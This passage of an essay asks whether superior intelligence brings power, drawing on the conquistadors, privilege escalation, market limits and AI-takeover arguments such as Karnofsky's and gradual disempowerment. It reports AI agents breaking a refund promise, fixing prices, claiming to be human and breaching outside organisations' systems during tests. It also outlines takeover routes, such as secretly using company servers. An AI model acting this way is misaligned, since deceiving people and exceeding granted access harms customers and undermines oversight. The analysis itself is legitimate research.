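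Guns did surprisingly little for the conquistadors. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he had read much of the history, Kokotajlo guessed that guns had mattered less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. Steel armour wasn't decisive either, since many Spaniards exchanged theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

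He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from another continent.

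For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so at least 98 percent of his army was not Spanish. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state with its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the war was almost a Mexican uprising with Spanish help. Kokotajlo calls military takeover a diplomatic process. Winning one battle brings a conqueror allies for the next, and people start to obey him because they expect others to. Guards obey a ruler for the same reason, but in Mexico this expectation helped a newcomer.

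The role of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, in the middle of the war. In Peru, an epidemic seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. A reader of the AI Impacts post argued that disease explains the conquests better than technology or strategy, noting that Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas and that Europeans could not conquer African states until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories.

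Kokotajlo's best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. No plague helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he was capturing harbours, which his ships could supply and reinforce. For Mexico and Peru, Kokotajlo's caveat seems right. Even an epidemic that killed nine people in ten would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered, but the epidemics also killed commanders and heirs, and survivors fighting over the succession are easy to divide.

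We also hear less about expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Cortés and Pizarro both nearly met the same fate.

There is no good reason to think that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Spanish sources can give that impression, but Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers infantilised the native population to justify their own conduct. Kokotajlo says that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning either, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. This does strengthen the conclusion that a small group can seize great power, but it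 makes the conquests weaker evidence that *intelligence* is what lets a small group do so. Kokotajlo suggests that an intelligence advantage might do for an AI what experience did for the Spaniards. It might, but the conquests aren't evidence either way, because neither side had such an advantage.

The two empires were more vulnerable than less centralised peoples because an invader could gain control of them by capturing one ruler. People all over Peru carried out the emperor Atahualpa's orders, so when Pizarro captured him, he could use Atahualpa to command them. The Maya had many rulers, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

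### Keys, locks and unintended ways in

Atahualpa had what *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls keyholder power, which a person has when institutions and devices respond to that person in particular. The paper compares gaining it to filling the world with locks to which you are the key. A rich man's bank responds to his password, identity papers and signature, so someone who understood business better than he does still couldn't sign for him.

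Cleverness is a poor substitute for a key such as a random password, which nobody can work out by thinking because it doesn't follow from anything. The author suggests that where access depends on such keys, intelligent people gain power by finding ways in that the designers never intended. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions on a system beyond those you were given. One way to do it is through a side channel, which is information that a system gives away by accident.

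A random password of eight letters has about 209 billion possibilities, and a genius would be no better at guessing it than anybody else. But if a lock checks the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. Someone who notices the delay can find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. Noticing the delay takes intelligence, and it cuts the maximum number of guesses by a factor of about a billion. However, this works only because the designer made a mistake. Engineers have known about this flaw for decades, and a properly made lock takes the same time to check every guess.

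Some security systems also have people monitoring them who can stop an intruder. In February 2016, hackers used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. They got away with only $81 million because banks blocked or recovered the rest. Even a successful intruder may have only a short time before the owners cut off access, and has to use that time to gain something more lasting.

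The post's author doubts that intelligence usually works this way on a large scale. Since humans invented systems of ownership and authority, and perhaps ever, no individual may have gained power as suddenly and drastically as people fear AI will. Such leaps may become harder as people put more of the world behind stronger locks. The author adds that political leaders may underestimate the danger because their own careers have taught them how much keys matter, while people who worry about AI are often self-taught outsiders and may overestimate it.

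The author also warns that in most situations, how fast someone's power grows depends mainly on how much they already have, rather than on their intelligence. If everyone's resources grew by 5 percent a year, a person who started with a thousandth of a rival's resources would still have a thousandth of them a century later. If that person's resources grew by 20 percent a year and the rival's by 5 percent, catching up would take about 52 years. Cortés's army grew more than a hundredfold in two years, but its new soldiers were already serving under other leaders, so he didn't have to raise and equip them from nothing.

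The author nevertheless suspects that a large enough advantage in intelligence would allow sudden jumps in power, such as a superintelligence inventing nanotechnology and taking over the surface of the planet. The author calls this example speculative, and whether it could happen depends on the materials and time the invention would need.

### Why a perfect forecaster can't earn without limit

Financial markets seem to offer a way round all these obstacles. A trader needs an account, but after that can make money by being right, without being liked or trusted. One might expect a superintelligence that predicted prices better than anyone else to end up owning everything.

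Yudkowsky and Soares explain why there is a limit to how much a trader can make from knowing something the market doesn't. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they imagine that nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario and that shares in Nintendo, which makes the games, cost a dollar. A fund that finds out about the games rushes to buy shares, which pushes the price up until it reflects what the fund knows and there is no more profit to make.

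In the simplest model, a share costs $P$ but is really worth $V$, and each share someone buys raises the price by $\lambda$. A trader who knows the true value keeps buying until the price reaches it, for a total profit of

$$\frac{(V-P)^2}{2\lambda}.$$

If a share costs $10 and is worth $14, and every million shares bought adds $1 to the price, a trader who knows this buys 4 million shares at an average of $12 and makes $8 million. A less perceptive trader who thinks the share is worth $13 stops after 3 million and makes $7.5 million. If the less perceptive trader buys first, the better one can make only $500,000. Being much better than the competition can therefore be worth little when the competition is already good.

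The perfect trader also needs $48 million to buy the shares. If it started with $1,000 and found one opportunity like this every month, it could reinvest its profits and reach that sum in just under three years. After that, it would make $8 million a month however rich it became, so its fast growth would stop. Superior prediction could therefore make up for a lack of money fairly quickly, which supports the weak conclusion.

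The mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, has met this limit with its Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman reported in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund had averaged returns of about 66 percent a year before fees since 1988. The firm kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because investing much more would have moved prices against it. At that rate of return, $10 billion would otherwise have grown to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Simons became one of the richest people in America, but his fortune was still a small fraction of the stock market's value.

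Nobody knows how much this would limit a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call a market efficient *relative to* someone's abilities when that person can't predict how its prices are wrong. Prices that look right to every human trader might therefore contain many errors that a superintelligence could see. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even people can sometimes beat the market, as some of their friends did by anticipating the effects of the Covid lockdowns. A superintelligence could presumably do so much more often, and it could start companies as well as trade shares.

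However, other traders who noticed that they always lost to the same buyer would offer it worse prices or stop dealing with it. Exchanges can also undo trades. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, so buyers who had bought shares for a penny had to give them back.

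## What changes when the intelligent agent is an AI

Trevithick, Cortés and Simons each had one brain, which worked at ordinary human speed and could be in only one place. Anyone who has an AI model and enough computers can run thousands of copies of it at once, in many places. Comparing an AI with one very clever person is therefore misleading, even if the AI is no cleverer than the person.

### Copies, speed and shared learning

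Suppose a company trains an AI that works as well as a good engineer. Finding a second human engineer as good might take months, while a second copy of the AI needs only the computing power to run it and starts with all the first copy's skills. The copies can also share what they learn, because the company can train the next version on all their work.

Roughly speaking, the same computers can run many copies slowly or a few copies quickly, and these help with different things. Imagine a project that would take one person 100 days of thinking. Ninety of those days could be divided among many workers, but the other ten have to happen in order. With $n$ workers who each think $s$ times as fast as a person, the project takes

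$$T = \frac{10 + 90/n}{s} \text{ days.}$$

Ninety workers at human speed finish in 11 days, and a million still need slightly more than 10. Ninety workers who think ten times as fast finish in just over one day. Extra copies therefore soon stop helping with this project, but extra speed keeps helping until the workers have to wait for something other than thinking, such as an experiment.

Copies of an AI also share the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss a given error less than 1 percent of the time. Three identical copies with the same blind spot will all miss it 20 percent of the time, as often as one copy would.

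### Karnofsky's population of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, centred his case on the number of AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if many AIs worked together to overthrow humanity. He assumes that each can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, rather than being far cleverer than people, as in the usual story.

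He takes his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ a second. The computing needed for training could then run one copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds,}$$

which is about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions.

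He suggests that people who feel safe because the AIs would have no bodies imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the Internet. He thinks we would worry about those humans, and should worry about the AIs for the same reason.

*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky assumes the whole population of AIs can coordinate smoothly. He does, and he says little about how they would do it beyond suggesting that they could email each other. But being able to send messages doesn't ensure cooperation. The Moscow plotters of 1991 had telephones, and their soldiers still didn't do what the plotters wanted. Copies of one model might find it easier to act together, since each could guess what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. That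 is less likely to work for models that rival companies have trained differently.

Another post on the forum, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or that the workers would be useful outside certain industries. It still considers an AI takeover plausible, and suggests that one wouldn't need so many workers. On the Pacific islands, the variety of fishing tools rose far more slowly than the population, which is another reason to discount the raw number of workers.

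The 300 million copies would also need a lot of hardware. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, so running all the copies at once would take more than 30 million chips. The chips alone would use over 20 gigawatts, about as much as twenty large nuclear reactors produce. Better chips would reduce both numbers, but people would still have to build the data centres and could cut off their power.

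Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks they could get around this by recruiting people to rent servers, or by secretly using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. He expects people to do most of the multiplying of AIs, because it would be profitable. If people instead ran very few AIs, he would worry about the spare computers that a single escaped AI could rent or break into.

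His argument only requires AIs to be about as intelligent as people. They are dangerous because of their number, which depends on the computers someone has supplied. So the argument gives a reason to fear AI, but it doesn't show that *superior* intelligence brings superior power.

### Firms without people

Patel describes how large numbers of AIs might organise themselves in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital, which he says have nothing to do with "raw IQ".

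Patel's example is Google, which has roughly 200,000 employees. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about most of their work from summaries that other people have filtered. Patel imagines an AI Pichai whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central copy absorbs what the others learn. The company could also copy an entire team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

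Patel borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies haven't multiplied until they replaced all the others. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, so they can't copy themselves. An automated company could, so Patel expects the best ones to spread and improve much faster than companies do now. He also expects them to be larger, because sharing information inside the firm would become so much easier. He doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, because a company that plans everything internally can lose track of what customers want and needs profits and losses to correct it.

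In an ordinary company, employees may pursue their own aims at the owners' expense. Patel thinks this problem would disappear among identical AI workers but get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders. The managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. The shareholders might keep the legal right to replace the managers but have no idea when to use it.

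Patel is only 25 percent sure that automated firms would work roughly like this. He writes that computing would replace talent as the limiting factor, and suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its central AI. If so, a company that was already rich could buy more thinking than its rivals, and its superior intelligence would be partly a result of its wealth.

### Handing over power because it pays

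Patel's automated firms wouldn't have to seize anything, since shareholders would set them up to make money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the whole of society and argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI seeks power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep many people reasonably content. If AI did the work instead, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted. Some states funded by oil revenue already depend less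 on their citizens, who tend to have less say.

AI could come to run a market without anyone deciding that it should. Companies would adopt AI because rivals that did so could decide faster and more cheaply. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, making employers even more dependent on AI. Suppose that firms run by AI start with 1 percent of a market and their sales grow 10 percent a year relative to everyone else's. They will have half the market after about 48 years, or after about 18 years if their sales grow 30 percent a year relative to everyone else's.

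Some remedies could make people more dependent. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money to citizens, they would rely on the government for income, while the government would no longer rely on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have a shrinking share of influence, from a worse one, in which AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

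The case rests on incentives and historical comparisons, so it is weakest on how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while AI still couldn't do certain essential jobs, the people who did those jobs would have a lot of bargaining power. They might have it for a while even if progress continued. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything, so rising wages wouldn't show that their worry was mistaken.

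An AI can gain power in this way without outwitting anyone. If it is better value than a human worker, people will choose to give it passwords and authority.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on human control

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that people and organisations will stay in control and that controlling AI will take up more of people's jobs. In terms of their diagram, an AI's capability would increase without a matching increase in its power.

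They also expect people to hand over decisions slowly. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That survey is two years old, and their stronger evidence comes from a case where mistakes were dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that had trusted it completely would have done worse than its more cautious rivals, so competition doesn't always favour whoever gives AI the most authority.

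Because they compare AI with people who use AI, they also see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, calls this approximately true "by construction". If we always count the person and the AI as one unit, any improvement in the AI also improves the unit, even when the person contributes nothing.

The reply's main example is chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of a human and a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines win at chess through speed. The reply answers that speed wasn't the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins, where humans were stuck at about 40 percent accuracy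 before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. But the researchers who got 40 percent were already using computer programs, which makes the comparison between humans and machines less clear.

The chess example shows that a machine can reach a point where a person's judgment no longer helps it. But chess programs still play only when somebody runs them, so the example doesn't show that the machine has gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about control even if they are wrong about intelligence.

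But human control leads to worse decisions when the AI is better at the task than the person in charge. A player who often overrules a stronger chess program will lose games, and an employer who needs to win will soon tell him to stop. He will then be in charge in name only. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this throughout the economy. It seems more likely in advertising, where a bad decision costs a little money, than in hospitals, where serious mistakes bring lawsuits and penalties from regulators.

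The reply is that, as Patel observes, the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and computers will be able to hire both people and other AIs. An AI would need money to do that, and several experiments have tested how well AI agents can make it.

### The same budget with a better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to separating intelligence from position. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget, let Claude, the company's AI model, buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed the employees, and then Claude agents bargained without further human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals the employees carried out.

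Anthropic ran three other versions of the market to collect data. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The goods, budgets and instructions were the same, so differences in the results should come from the models.

Users of Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth roughly an eighth of the price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

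People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as Opus users gave theirs, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. This fits the worry that people could gradually lose out to better AI without objecting.

So better thinking brought more money from the same starting position, at least in this small group of volunteers. The effect is easier to see than the correlation of 0.07 between intelligence and negotiating success among people, perhaps because the two models differ more from each other than most people do. If the agents could have traded for years and reinvested their gains, the advantage might have grown very large. But they had only a week, and all the money and goods belonged to the employees.

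Vending-Bench, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, lasts longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an AI agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports scores of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of Claude's success came from promising a customer a refund and then not paying it.

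In a later test, three newer models ran competing machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times that amount. The estimate isn't the score of a person who played, and the comparison may be unfair because the models had to share customers with rivals. Even so, the gap suggests that models that excel at mathematics and programming still have a lot to learn about running a small business.

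The three models also agreed to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. This shows that AI agents can break agreements with each other, but the three were different models with competing goals, so copies of one model might behave differently.

### An AI with a shop

Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

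In December 2025, Anthropic reported much better results from a second phase. The shop had expanded to New York and London and now rarely ended a week at a loss. But besides introducing newer models, Anthropic had shown the shopkeeper what each item had cost, given it better research tools and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these checks among the most useful changes. The employees had also begun to tire of pestering the shopkeeper for discounts. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence.

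Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, which used the same model. The manager cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager, which shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The identical managers in Patel's company could also share the same weaknesses.

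People still stocked the shelves, and a human had to approve every purchase because the AI had no access to payments. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of control in mind, and it worked in the office. But the AI was still easy to fool. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated their own version of the machine into giving away its entire stock.

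Andon Labs later gave an AI much more authority. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude, found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also interviewed job applicants and applied for a loan. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive.

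By April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent accounts for roughly half of that. A visitor in September found the shop still losing money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive about a Stockholm café that Andon Labs also put under an AI's control, but it covers only the first two weeks, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers.

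Luna has also dismissed a worker. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of his 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Luna could dismiss him because Andon Labs, his legal employer, let it make the decision. The company had given Luna a manager's powers before Luna had shown that it could manage a shop.

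### What the owners earn

AI models have made far more money for the companies that own them. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $13,000, the amount Luna had lost by April, about every six seconds. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI was earning a similar amount. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the companies keep less than these figures because running the models is expensive.

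Customers pay because the models can do useful work, so the revenue is evidence that the models' intelligence is valuable. But the companies own the computers, the bank accounts and the customer contracts. The models own nothing, which leaves them worse off than Trevithick, who at least had a patent. The companies can still spend the revenue on computers to run more copies of the models, so the number of AIs can grow very quickly without any AI having money of its own.

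In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Both developers then paused some training or testing, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

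These agents used skill to get past barriers, which is privilege escalation in the technical sense. They also started from a good position, since the developers had supplied their computers and tools. The developers could stop the agents because they controlled the machines the agents ran on.

The pauses are some evidence that restraint is possible under competition, because two close rivals both gave up time. But some of the pauses lasted only a few weeks, which is a much smaller sacrifice than checking an AI's decisions for as long as it is in use. Developers also have to notice what an agent is doing before they can stop it.
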